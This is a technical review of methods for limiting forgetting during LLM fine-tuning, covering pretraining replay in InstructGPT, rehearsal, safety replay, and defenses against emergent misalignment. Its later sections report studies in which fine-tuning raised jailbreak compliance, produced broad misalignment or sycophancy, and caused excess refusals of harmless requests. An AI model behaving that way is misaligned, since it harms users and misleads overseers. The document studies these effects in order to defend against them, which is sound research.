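The first expectation is the usual reward with a KL penalty, taken over customer prompts x and the model's own responses y. The second is the next-token objective on passages z from the pretraining data, weighted by γ. Setting γ to zero gives plain PPO.

Suppose preference training lowers the probability of the correct next word in a French translation from 0.5 to 0.05. The loss on that word, −ln p, rises from 0.69 to 3.00. When the pretraining mix includes similar text, training on it raises the probability again, regardless of the reward model's scores.

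The average loss on pretraining text is a constant plus a forward KL divergence:

E[−ln π(z)] = H + KL(P_text‖π).

Here P_text is the distribution of pretraining text and H is its entropy, which does not depend on the model. The divergence measures distance from the data, not from an earlier model, so reducing it can improve the starting model as well as preserve it.

Values of γ are hard to compare across projects because they depend on the scale of the reward and on whether the code sums or averages log-probabilities over tokens. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explored the same objective, also to limit the loss of language skills and knowledge during PPO.

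### What each batch contains

OpenAI trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Each batch had 512 episodes, split into eight minibatches of 64. An episode is one prompt and the model's response to it. For each minibatch, the training code computed the PPO gradient and then the gradient on pretraining text, multiplied the second by γ, and added the two. The pretraining text was a random sample of GPT-3's training data.

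The mix had eight pretraining passages for every episode, or 512 per minibatch. A full run of 256,000 episodes used about 2 million passages but only about 31,000 different prompts.

The ratio of passages to episodes sets how much pretraining text the model sees, and γ sets the weight given to that text. With γ fixed, a higher ratio gives a less noisy estimate of the same gradient. At a ratio of 4, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. A ratio of 32 gave better human ratings in preliminary experiments but took several times as long. The researchers chose 8, which doubled training time compared with using no pretraining text. The PPO-ptx run for the largest model still took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

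The researchers also mixed 10% pretraining data into the human demonstrations used to train the starting model, having found that this helped the later PPO stage. The plain PPO models began from this kind of starting model, so a pipeline with no pretraining text at any stage might have lost more capability than they did.

### Tuning γ and β

The researchers varied γ on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and tracked two reading-comprehension tests. DROP asks questions that require counting or comparing facts in a passage, and SQuADv2 includes questions that the passage does not answer. Setting γ to 20 or more reversed the losses on both tests. Raising γ also lowered the reward on held-out prompts, but the drop was small at a suitable value. A γ of 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes, and the exact choice barely affected human ratings.

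They then set γ to zero and raised β. Even at β = 2.0, 100 times the default, the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty probably fell short because it covered only customer prompts, which were mostly requests to write, brainstorm or chat and rarely resembled the benchmark questions. The reference model in this sweep was the pretrained GPT-3 model, so the problem was not a reference model that had already lost the skills.

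The KL penalty was still needed alongside the pretraining mix, because web text gives no information about whether a response is exploiting the reward model. With the mix in place, human ratings were best at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

The mix also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run of the two smaller models with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. But the mix did not prevent forgetting over longer training. When the researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long, its DROP and SQuADv2 scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

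### How much of the loss came back

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. The supervised model learned only from human demonstrations. DROP, SQuADv2 and QuAC (questions in a conversation) use F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Translation uses BLEU, a similar overlap measure, and HellaSwag uses accuracy.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
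|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO-ptx recovered about three-quarters of the performance lost on DROP and translation, and all of it on SQuADv2. It outperformed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, where the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a paragraph. This task closely resembles next-token prediction, so extra training on ordinary text may directly improve performance on it.

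Recovery was weaker when the prompt contained no worked examples. GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, plain PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx only 15.2. The supervised model scored 15.8, so most of this loss probably came from learning to answer like an assistant, before any preference training. F1 penalizes extra words, so a correct answer in a full sentence scores lower than a short one. The supervised model matched GPT-3 on DROP when the prompt included examples, so much of its loss looks like a change in default answer format. Pretraining text does little to teach a model to give the short answers that score well on F1.

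### What happened to human preference and truthfulness

Adding pretraining text did not change labelers' preferences much on prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. On a second set of prompts, written by customers for the original GPT-3, PPO-ptx did slightly worse than plain PPO at the larger model sizes.

The change in truthfulness was larger. The researchers tested the models on TruthfulQA's 817 questions with three prompts: six example questions with answers, an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and both together. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that were true, then the percentage that were both true and informative.

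| Prompt | Parameters | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1.3 billion | 31.2 / 19.3 | 54.6 / 52.4 | 29.7 / 28.5 |
| Examples | 6 billion | 22.0 / 18.6 | 58.6 / 57.4 | 47.6 / 46.4 |
| Examples | 175 billion | 28.4 / 25.1 | 75.5 / 75.2 | 71.2 / 68.9 |
| Instruction | 1.3 billion | 34.0 / 21.2 | 63.4 / 55.9 | 35.5 / 33.9 |
| Instruction | 6 billion | 41.4 / 21.2 | 92.8 / 18.7 | 73.3 / 35.0 |
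| Instruction | 175 billion | 57.0 / 22.6 | 87.9 / 38.2 | 81.5 / 49.4 |
| Both | 1.3 billion | 33.5 / 21.8 | 80.7 / 78.9 | 32.2 / 24.2 |
| Both | 6 billion | 34.8 / 26.7 | 76.0 / 70.4 | 49.4 / 39.9 |
| Both | 175 billion | 43.8 / 24.2 | 94.4 / 58.8 | 61.0 / 31.5 |

The mix lowered the share of true answers in all nine comparisons. The largest model's score fell from 94.4% to 61.0% with both prompts. The smallest model's score fell from 54.6% to 29.7% with examples alone, slightly below GPT-3's score.

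A model can score high on truthfulness by declining to answer, since "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. With the instruction alone, half of the largest PPO model's answers were true but uninformative. Mixing in pretraining text reduced these to about a third and raised the share of true and informative answers from 38.2% to 49.4%, but false answers also rose, from 12.1% to 18.5%. Whether the overall change is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

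Greater willingness to answer does not explain the other results. In seven of the nine comparisons, the mix also lowered the share of answers that were both true and informative. With both prompts, the largest model gave false answers 39% of the time, up from under 6%, and its share of useful answers fell by almost half.

The size of these drops is uncertain because trained models scored the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that the automatic scores overstated the PPO models' gains. Human ratings showed small but significant improvements over GPT-3, except for the smallest PPO-ptx model (1.3 billion parameters), which did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size. The human ratings therefore support a real loss of truthfulness in that model, but the size of the loss in the larger models is unclear.

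One plausible cause of the TruthfulQA results is that web text repeats the misconceptions the benchmark tests, so training on more of it makes the model more likely to repeat them again. Ouyang and colleagues warn that mixing in pretraining data could bring back undesirable behavior present in that data, but they did not test whether this explains the results.

### Toxicity and bias

Mixing in pretraining text had no consistent effect on toxicity. The researchers asked the models to continue 5,000 passages and scored the results automatically from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more toxic text. For the largest model, the mix changed the average score from 0.228 to 0.234 with no instruction and from 0.205 to 0.196 with an instruction to be respectful. With an instruction to write biased and offensive text, the average rose from 0.382 to 0.512 for the 6-billion-parameter model but fell from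 0.427 to 0.400 for the largest.

To test for bias, the researchers gave the models pairs of sentences that differed in a detail such as a pronoun. They measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the two, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for no preference. On Winogender, which concerns gender and occupation, the largest models scored 0.735 for GPT-3, 0.618 for PPO and 0.737 for PPO-ptx. Mixing in pretraining text thus undid the extra certainty that PPO had introduced. This measure does not distinguish stereotyped choices from others, so a lower score does not necessarily mean a more prejudiced model.

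### How little text can be enough

InstructGPT mixed in a large amount of pretraining text, but later work on ordinary fine-tuning suggests that far less can sometimes be enough. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters to predict text from 12 domains, including scientific papers, emails and code. Across 1,500 runs, the researchers replaced 0% to 5% of the fine-tuning data with pretraining text. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text, and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text from the new domain was lowest.

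Their main finding is that 1% of pretraining text was enough to prevent most forgetting, with almost no effect on the new domain. They fitted this formula for each domain:

L_after = L_before + A × D^b / ((1 + Bp) × N)^a + E.

L is the loss on pretraining text, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the fraction of pretraining text. The other letters are fitted constants. Forgetting grows with the amount of fine-tuning data and shrinks with model size. Adding pretraining text reduces forgetting as much as multiplying the model's size by (1 + Bp) would. For scientific papers, B is 544, so a model trained with 1% pretraining text forgets about as much as a model 6.4 times its size trained without any.

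Putting their fitted constants into the formula gives these predicted rises in loss after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens. Each cell gives the rise with no pretraining text, then the rise with 1% pretraining text.

| New domain | 41 million parameters | 1.27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 1.82 / 0.12 | 0.20 / 0.06 |
| Scientific papers | 0.68 / 0.22 | 0.11 / 0.07 |
| Code | 0.62 / 0.15 | 0.12 / 0.06 |
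| Wikipedia | 0.17 / 0.11 | 0.07 / 0.06 |

The benefit is greatest for small models and for domains unlike the pretraining data. In the larger model, most of the forgetting that remains with 1% pretraining text is the constant E, about 0.05 to 0.06, which adding more pretraining text does not remove. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to fine-tuning at a constant learning rate, which undoes some of the benefit of gradually lowering the rate at the end of pretraining. They note that this would happen even if all the new data were pretraining text.

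The formula predicted the pretraining loss of larger runs to within about 0.8%, using constants fitted on models of up to 334 million parameters and up to 3 million fine-tuning tokens. A developer could therefore choose p from small experiments, at least for this kind of training.

The 1% figure does not transfer directly to preference training. In the InstructGPT experiments, four pretraining passages per episode often did not stop the loss on pretraining text from rising. Reinforcement learning optimizes a reward instead of imitating text, and its gradients are noisier. The two proportions also differ in meaning, because p sets both the amount of text and its weight in the domain experiments, while γ sets the weight separately in PPO-ptx. Bethune and colleagues also did not measure benchmark performance, and a small rise in average loss could hide a large decline in one skill.

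### Replay can also help the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing pretraining text into fine-tuning can speed up learning, even though some of each update goes to old material. They pretrained 150-million-parameter models on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction following. In some runs they mixed web text into fine-tuning and shortened pretraining to match, so the total number of steps stayed the same.

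The best mix lowered the loss on the new task in all three domains. Standard fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much data to match it on instructions, 1.49 times as much on mathematics and 1.09 times as much on code. Replay also reduced forgetting of the web text.

Kotha and Liang offer two possible explanations. The loss jumps during the first few steps of fine-tuning, and replay may soften that jump or give the model more steps to recover from it. Replay may also keep the model from overfitting a small dataset. They illustrate the second explanation with a linear regression on 400 variables, where mixing in old data points reduced overfitting to noisy new ones. Penalizing the size of the coefficients worked even better in the regression, but weight decay, the closest equivalent in a language model, gave only small and inconsistent gains.

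The method also helped larger models. Mixing general instruction data into web-navigation training for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved accuracy by up to 4.5%, from a baseline of 32.9%. Mixing web text into Basque training for the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B improved accuracy on a Basque commonsense test by up to 2%. If a fraction ρ of the steps goes to replay, keeping the same amount of new data requires 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, so a half-and-half mix doubles the number of steps.

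Preference training may benefit less from replay. Replay helped most when the new data had been rare in pretraining, and stopped helping when the researchers moved three-quarters of the code data into the earlier stage. A model that has already had instruction training has seen many responses like those in preference data. The InstructGPT results fit this expectation, since mixing in pretraining text left labeler preference about the same.

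### When the original data is private

OpenAI could sample from GPT-3's training data because it had built the model. Most developers who fine-tune an open-weight model cannot do this, because few companies release their pretraining data. They can instead use a public text dataset or text generated by the model itself.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared these options by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. For the public substitute, they used pretraining data for OLMo 3, an open model. They generated text by giving the Llama model only the token that marks the start of a document. Even after instruction training, the model produced passages resembling pretraining data, such as a medical trial report, a retelling of Cinderella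 and Python code.

Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than mixing in no text, probably because the model then had to learn another developer's mixture of text as well as Verilog. Penalizing the forward KL divergence from the starting model on the same text, which only trains the model to keep its earlier predictions, almost eliminated forgetting. This worked equally well on the OLMo text and on the model's own samples.

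The difference between next-token training and a forward KL penalty depends on where the text comes from. If the starting model generates it, the two losses have the same gradient on average, but next-token training is noisier because it uses only the sampled token, while the KL penalty uses the probabilities of every possible next token. If the text comes from elsewhere, next-token training pulls the model towards that text, while the KL penalty still pulls it towards its earlier behavior.

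When the original data is unavailable, a KL penalty on substitute text therefore looks safer than the loss used in PPO-ptx, though it requires running the frozen model on that text or storing its predictions. The penalty might also avoid some of the harm to truthfulness, since it does not train the model to reproduce misconceptions in the text. But Marek and colleagues tested it only in supervised training of a small model on one narrow task, so both advantages still need testing in preference training.

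Substitute text did not cause a similar problem for Kotha and Liang, who used ordinary next-token training throughout. They chose text resembling each model's most recent training stage: instruction data for the instruct model and web text for the pretrained one. Marek and colleagues gave web text to an instruct model. That mismatch may explain the different results, although the studies also measured different things. Matching the replay data to the model's last training stage still seems a sensible default.

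The problem does not arise when a model's developers publish its training data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data is public, so the Jupiter-N team could combine original examples with text generated by the unmodified model.

### Coverage and the choice of text

A random sample of pretraining text directly protects a skill only if the sample contains examples of it. Bethune and colleagues describe one run in which the model had seen about 600,000 pretraining tokens, or roughly 580 passages, when it reached its best loss on the new domain. If a skill appeared in one passage in 10,000, a sample of that size would miss it about 94% of the time, while the 2 million passages in an InstructGPT run would contain about 200 examples. A very small sample can be enough to preserve common skills, but preserving a rare language or programming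 library may require a much larger sample or deliberately selected text.

Repeating a small sample of pretraining text works less well than using a varied one. Bethune and colleagues limited the pretraining text available to their smallest model to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens. The smallest amounts were enough for short runs, but in long runs the model trained on the same passages many times and overfitted them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

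Even a well-chosen mix cannot preserve everything if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues showed this with a 6-million-parameter model trained on English and then on Spanish. After pretraining on 20 tokens per parameter, the model could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, it could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other, even with a KL penalty on its own generated text. Small commercial models can face a similar limit, since some developers train them on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run.

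Developers can also choose text for its effect on alignment. Ouyang and colleagues suggest filtering toxic passages out of the mix or adding synthetic instructions, though they tested neither. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to existing training mixes improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. That text was added before post-training, but similar text could be mixed in during preference training. Developers who try this should measure truthfulness and refusals as well as benchmark scores, because the InstructGPT mix restored reading comprehension but lowered truthfulness in the same run.

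Later sections cover Lin and colleagues' comparison of replaying pretraining data with averaging weights, and which current models still use an auxiliary loss of this kind.

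## Replaying earlier instruction and safety data

Replay repeats examples from earlier instruction or safety training during a later stage. Developers need it because preference training can weaken instruction-following, and later training on an ordinary task can weaken refusals. In *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), Llama 3 8B Instruct's rate of harmful answers to one set of jailbreak prompts rose from 10.5% to 22.9% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Mixing web text into later training probably does little to protect refusals, because web text contains few examples of an assistant declining a dangerous request.

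Most of the evidence comes from supervised training on new tasks, so it is more relevant to keeping alignment in later training stages than to keeping abilities during preference fine-tuning.

### Stored examples and self-synthesized rehearsal

The simplest form of replay is to store a fraction of each earlier dataset and add it to the new one. This requires access to the earlier data, which is often private, like pretraining text.

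Self-synthesized rehearsal has the model write the examples. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, use three steps:

1. The base model sees two sample tasks and writes a new one in the same style, with an answer. The researchers use the base model because fine-tuning tends to damage the ability to learn from examples in a prompt.
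2. The latest model answers the new task again, and its answer replaces the first one. The example then reflects what the latest model knows.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the examples, and the researchers keep those nearest the center of each group. This gives a varied set with few oddities.

They trained Llama-2-7B on five tasks in turn, including question answering, summarization and translation, with 2,000 examples of each. The scores below measure overlap with reference answers and are averaged over three task orders.

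| Replay | Final average score | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | −42.4 |
| 1% of stored examples | 49.7 | −4.0 |
| 10% of stored examples | 50.3 | −3.0 |
| Self-synthesized examples | 52.2 | −0.8 |
| All five tasks trained together | 53.1 | n/a |

Storing 20 examples per task prevented most of the forgetting, and storing 200 added little. Self-synthesized rehearsal did better, using 200 synthetic examples per task and 20 real ones as samples. Keeping the real prompts but having the latest model rewrite the answers also beat plain stored replay. The advantage over stored replay seems to come largely from using the model's own answers, which fits the earlier evidence that on-policy data causes less forgetting.

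Replay protected broader abilities less evenly. When the experiment was repeated without replay on Alpaca-7B, a model with general instruction training, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 21.1% to 8.8% and its MMLU score fell from 41.0% to 34.1%. Self-synthesized rehearsal brought these back to 19.7% and 37.1%, recovering 89% of the lost win rate but only 43% of the lost MMLU score. Stored replay gave similar results. The replayed examples were general instructions, which exercise chat more directly than exam knowledge.

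Developers can also target the synthetic examples at particular abilities. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* describes targeting chat, instruction following and reasoning. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) proposes reconstructing a general instruction dataset from the model and mixing it with data from the new domain.

### Safety examples written by the model

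GR-SAP applies the same idea to safety. The model writes safety-related requests and answers them. The researchers remove duplicates, irrelevant requests and text that is unusually predictable or unpredictable. A separate safety classifier flags unsafe answers, which the researchers revise instead of discarding. During fine-tuning, 10% of the examples come from this set, and half of those have revised answers if there are enough.

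The KL divergence between the original safety data and the synthetic data splits into two parts:

KL(original‖synthetic) = KL(original requests‖synthetic requests) + average KL(original answers‖model's answers).

The first part depends on whether the model's requests cover the same topics as the original data. The second part is small if the original safety training worked.

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five tasks in mathematics, common sense and medicine. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning. AEGIS and BeaverTails are public safety datasets. Of the four models, only OLMo 2 had original safety data that its developers had released.

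| Safety data in the mix | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| AEGIS | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| BeaverTails | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| Original data | 0.60 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| GR-SAP | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

The synthetic data worked about as well as OLMo 2's original data. Public data was riskier. BeaverTails left three of the four models much less safe than training without safety data did. Fang and colleagues attribute such failures to weak verification and narrow coverage.

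GR-SAP usually lowered task accuracy by less than one point, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a pronoun test and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions. AEGIS gave Mistral a slightly lower harmful rate and better accuracy on both tests.

GR-SAP can improve alignment as well as preserve it. Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on the jailbreak prompts fell from 10.5% before fine-tuning to below 1%, probably because the revised answers teach it to refuse requests it used to accept. The evaluation measured only task accuracy and harmful answers, so it would not show whether the model had also started refusing harmless requests.

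### Imitating answers or matching predictions

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured that side effect. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, adding the same 500 replay examples to the 5,000 examples of each task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. The loss was

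task loss + b × (loss on the replay answers) + a × (squared distance from the starting model's logits).

Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. Setting b = 1 and a = 0 trains the model to imitate the replay answers, which came from a public dataset. Setting b = 0 and a = 1 trains it to keep its original predictions on the same text.

| Replay on Mistral | Change in harmful compliance | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
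|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers | −51.1 points | +53.4 points |
| Matching original predictions | −5.4 points | +5.1 points |

Both columns compare the final model with the starting one. Imitation made Mistral much safer, but also made it refuse far more harmless requests from a test whose prompts are designed to look dangerous. Matching predictions changed both behaviors little. Llama showed the same contrast, and using both losses together reduced the excess refusals.

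If the starting model already behaves well, matching its predictions seems better for retaining alignment. If it complies with too many harmful requests, as Mistral did, matching will preserve that fault. Combined replay barely changed scores on the three training tasks, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the excess refusals.

### Training on instructions and preferences together

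Replay partly restores the earlier training objective, while joint training keeps both objectives active throughout. For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, with an instruction loss of (θ − 1)² and a preference loss of (θ + 1)². Training fully on one and then the other ends with a loss of 4 on the first and 0 on the second. Training on both together ends at θ = 0, where each loss is 1.

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that, for a simplified language model and some datasets, running DPO and then instruction training never reaches the best compromise between the two objectives, however long training continues. The KL-style term in DPO does not remove the problem, because the instruction data and preference data contain different prompts.

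The obvious remedy computes both losses at every step, but this takes more time and memory. The researchers propose two cheaper methods:

- ALRIGHT chooses one loss at random for each step. If the desired weight on preferences is 25%, it picks the DPO loss a quarter of the time. Its gap from the best compromise shrinks towards zero as training continues.
- MAXRIGHT compares how far each loss is from its own best value, after weighting, and trains on whichever is further behind. To save computation, it can make a full comparison only every few steps.

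The researchers trained Llama-3-8B with LoRA on human preferences from HH-RLHF and on GPT-4's answers to instructions. Each cell gives MMLU accuracy, then the win rate against responses in the preference dataset, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Method | 25% preference training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 73.2 / 57.2 | 72.8 / 65.6 | 72.7 / 59.4 |
| Both losses at every step | 73.5 / 81.9 | 73.4 / 84.2 | 72.3 / 88.4 |
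| ALRIGHT | 74.7 / 88.3 | 72.7 / 85.8 | 75.5 / 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 / 86.6 | 73.4 / 86.1 | 74.2 / 83.8 |

Joint training raised the win rate by 19 to 31 points. Computing both losses took up to 58% longer than sequential training, while the alternating methods added little time. The MMLU differences were small and went in both directions. The study gives stronger evidence about retained alignment than about lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues cite it for a 2% loss on MMLU, but its table has no score from before training, so it cannot show how much knowledge the model lost.

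### Seven ways to use a small alignment dataset

A developer rarely has examples of every behavior that training might damage. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven approaches to test whether a small, incomplete alignment dataset could also protect behaviors it doesn't cover.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Mixing | Trains on alignment and task examples together, sometimes giving the alignment examples extra weight |
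| KL penalty | Penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the alignment examples |
| Representation constraint | Penalizes changes in its internal activations on those examples, at every layer |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each task update that lies along the alignment gradient |
| DPO | Trains on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers alongside the task |
| SafeLoRA and O-LoRA | Restrict the low-rank weight updates in two different ways |

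If the task gradient is (3, 4) and the alignment gradient is (1, 0), gradient projection keeps only (0, 4). A small step in that direction leaves the alignment loss almost unchanged.

Their main experiment involved emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task produces bad behavior across many unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that this differs from the loss of refusals because the model's behavior can also worsen on ordinary questions. Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to keep it aligned on everything else. The bad advice stood in for any behavior that a developer wants in one setting but not in others. The alignment data consisted of about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

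An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 100. The starting model never scored below 80, so the researchers counted anything lower as misaligned. They plotted misalignment on medical questions, the intended task, against alignment on general questions.

Mixing in the alignment examples without extra weight slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved it, but the model then learned less of the medical task. Every method had some trade-off between alignment and learning the task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-off curves, and longer training with the KL penalty improved its curve further. SafeLoRA did worse than the others, and the plots omit O-LoRA because it did so badly.

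The second experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. Some prompts asked for the answer, while others proposed an answer that was always correct and asked for confirmation, so the model learned to agree with the user. It got better at arithmetic, including a related operation that wasn't in the data, but it also confirmed more false claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine. To separate sycophancy from ignorance, the researchers counted only cases where the model gave the right answer when asked directly.

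In this experiment, the alignment data consisted of corrections to users who were wrong about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and resistance to false claims, and the KL penalty and representation constraint also looked promising. With six training runs per method, the confidence intervals were wide, so the ranking is uncertain. The KL penalty is the only method the researchers singled out as promising in both experiments.

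The gap between mixing and the KL penalty is surprising because, as a commenter on the work pointed out, the two should have similar effects if the alignment answers come from the starting model. If the answers come from elsewhere, the gap may have the same cause as in Marek and colleagues' experiment, where a KL penalty on substitute text protected the model better than ordinary training on that text.

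### Why a small alignment set can be overfitted

Azarbal and colleagues reproduced the failure of mixing in a simpler task. They trained a Gemma model to assign colors to points on a plane by a rule that depended on an accompanying word. The words came from seven categories, including animals, foods, positive emotions and random strings. The model learned the rule perfectly, even for new words.

They then reversed the colors for positive emotions only. The model learned the change but applied it too widely, and its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Next they added 20 examples that used one word from another category, such as a food. The model got that word right but usually still failed on other words in that category.

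Two rules fit the new training data equally well. One reverses the colors only for positive emotions, and the other reverses them for everything except that one food. The training loss can therefore reach zero while most of the old behavior is still missing. Similarly, a model can learn to answer 300 alignment examples properly without restoring the general disposition behind them.

Replaying a wider variety of words helped. With five words from one category, accuracy rose on the rest of that category and often on others. Accuracy on random strings recovered quickly, sometimes with a single replayed word. Negative emotion words were the hardest to protect, and they are also the closest in meaning to the words whose rule had changed.

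Similarly, in the sycophancy experiment, only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on those problems. Developers should therefore collect alignment examples close to the new task as well as a broad sample. Testing on prompts similar to the replay data would overstate the protection, because it would mostly measure performance on what the model had just been trained on.

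### Defenses against emergent misalignment and their costs

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, with mixed-in data working better than a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, and compared these defenses:

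- A KL penalty and a penalty on changes in internal features, both computed on the training task itself.
- A persona vector, which adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training. The weights then have less reason to move in that direction, and the researchers remove the vector afterwards.
- Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, so that bad behavior becomes tied to the instruction.
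- Interleaving, which adds harmless chat examples equal to 5% of the task data.

The researchers also developed a way to select which examples to interleave, scoring each one by how much less probable its answer is under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned one. If the average loss per token is 2.0 for the misaligned models and 1.0 for the aligned one, the score is about 1. Refusals often scored highest, but including them made the trained model less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out.

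The first three columns below are averages over the four harmful datasets. "Narrow task" is the rate of harmful answers within the trained subject, where a higher number means the model learned what the data taught. The last three columns give accuracy on harmless tasks, which were arithmetic with operator meanings swapped, questions in Faroese, and GSM8K. The GSM8K runs used reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter model.

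| Defense | Broad misalignment | Narrow task | Incoherent answers | Swapped operators | Faroese | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 | 37.7 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Feature penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 | 37.7 | 39.5 | n/a |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 39.2 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 | 38.4 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
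| Random interleaving | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 | 38.2 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 | 38.5 | 40.3 | n/a |

Selected interleaving removed about 95% of the broad misalignment with almost no loss of learning. The KL penalty removed over 90% but roughly halved what the model learned of the narrow tasks and kept it from learning the swapped operators at all. The persona vector worked well in supervised training, but in reinforcement learning it left the model far below its original 66.3% on GSM8K.

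Varying the strength of the KL penalty traces a trade-off curve. These are the results for the medical dataset.

| Penalty weight | Broad misalignment | Harmful medical answers (the trained task) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Much of the disagreement with *Selective Generalization* is probably due to which data the penalty was applied to. Kaczér and colleagues penalized changes on the task data, where the model has to change to learn the task. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal and colleagues penalized changes on separate alignment data, which left the model free to learn the task. Neither study tested both approaches.

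The amount of data probably doesn't explain the disagreement about mixing, since adding 5% to 5,400 task examples gives 270 interleaved examples, about as many as Azarbal and colleagues used. The diversity of the data may explain it. The interleaved examples covered a wide range of ordinary requests, and Azarbal and colleagues also got better results from mixing when they switched to a more diverse dataset.

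With a 32-billion-parameter model, 5% selected data was less effective. It lowered broad misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5% on average, while the KL penalty lowered it to 2.8% and the persona vector to 0.6%. Adding 50% more data reduced misalignment substantially further. Most of these results come from single training runs.

The measurements are also fragile. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that misalignment scores shift substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once, but that differences in response length explained most of the effect. After the researchers matched the lengths, further training could again make the models misaligned. Some of the benefit of interleaving could have a similar cause, so developers should match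 the length and style of safe and harmful examples before attributing the benefit to their content.

### Preparing the model for later training

All of these defenses depend on whoever does the later training. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead change the original preference training so that its results survive ordinary fine-tuning. Their method, FRPO, looks for a policy π that keeps a high reward under the worst change within a KL limit ρ:

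maximize over π: min E_Q[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), where the minimum covers every policy Q with KL(Q‖π) ≤ ρ.

Here Q is the model after someone else has fine-tuned it. The limit applies on average across prompts, so Q may change a lot on some of them.

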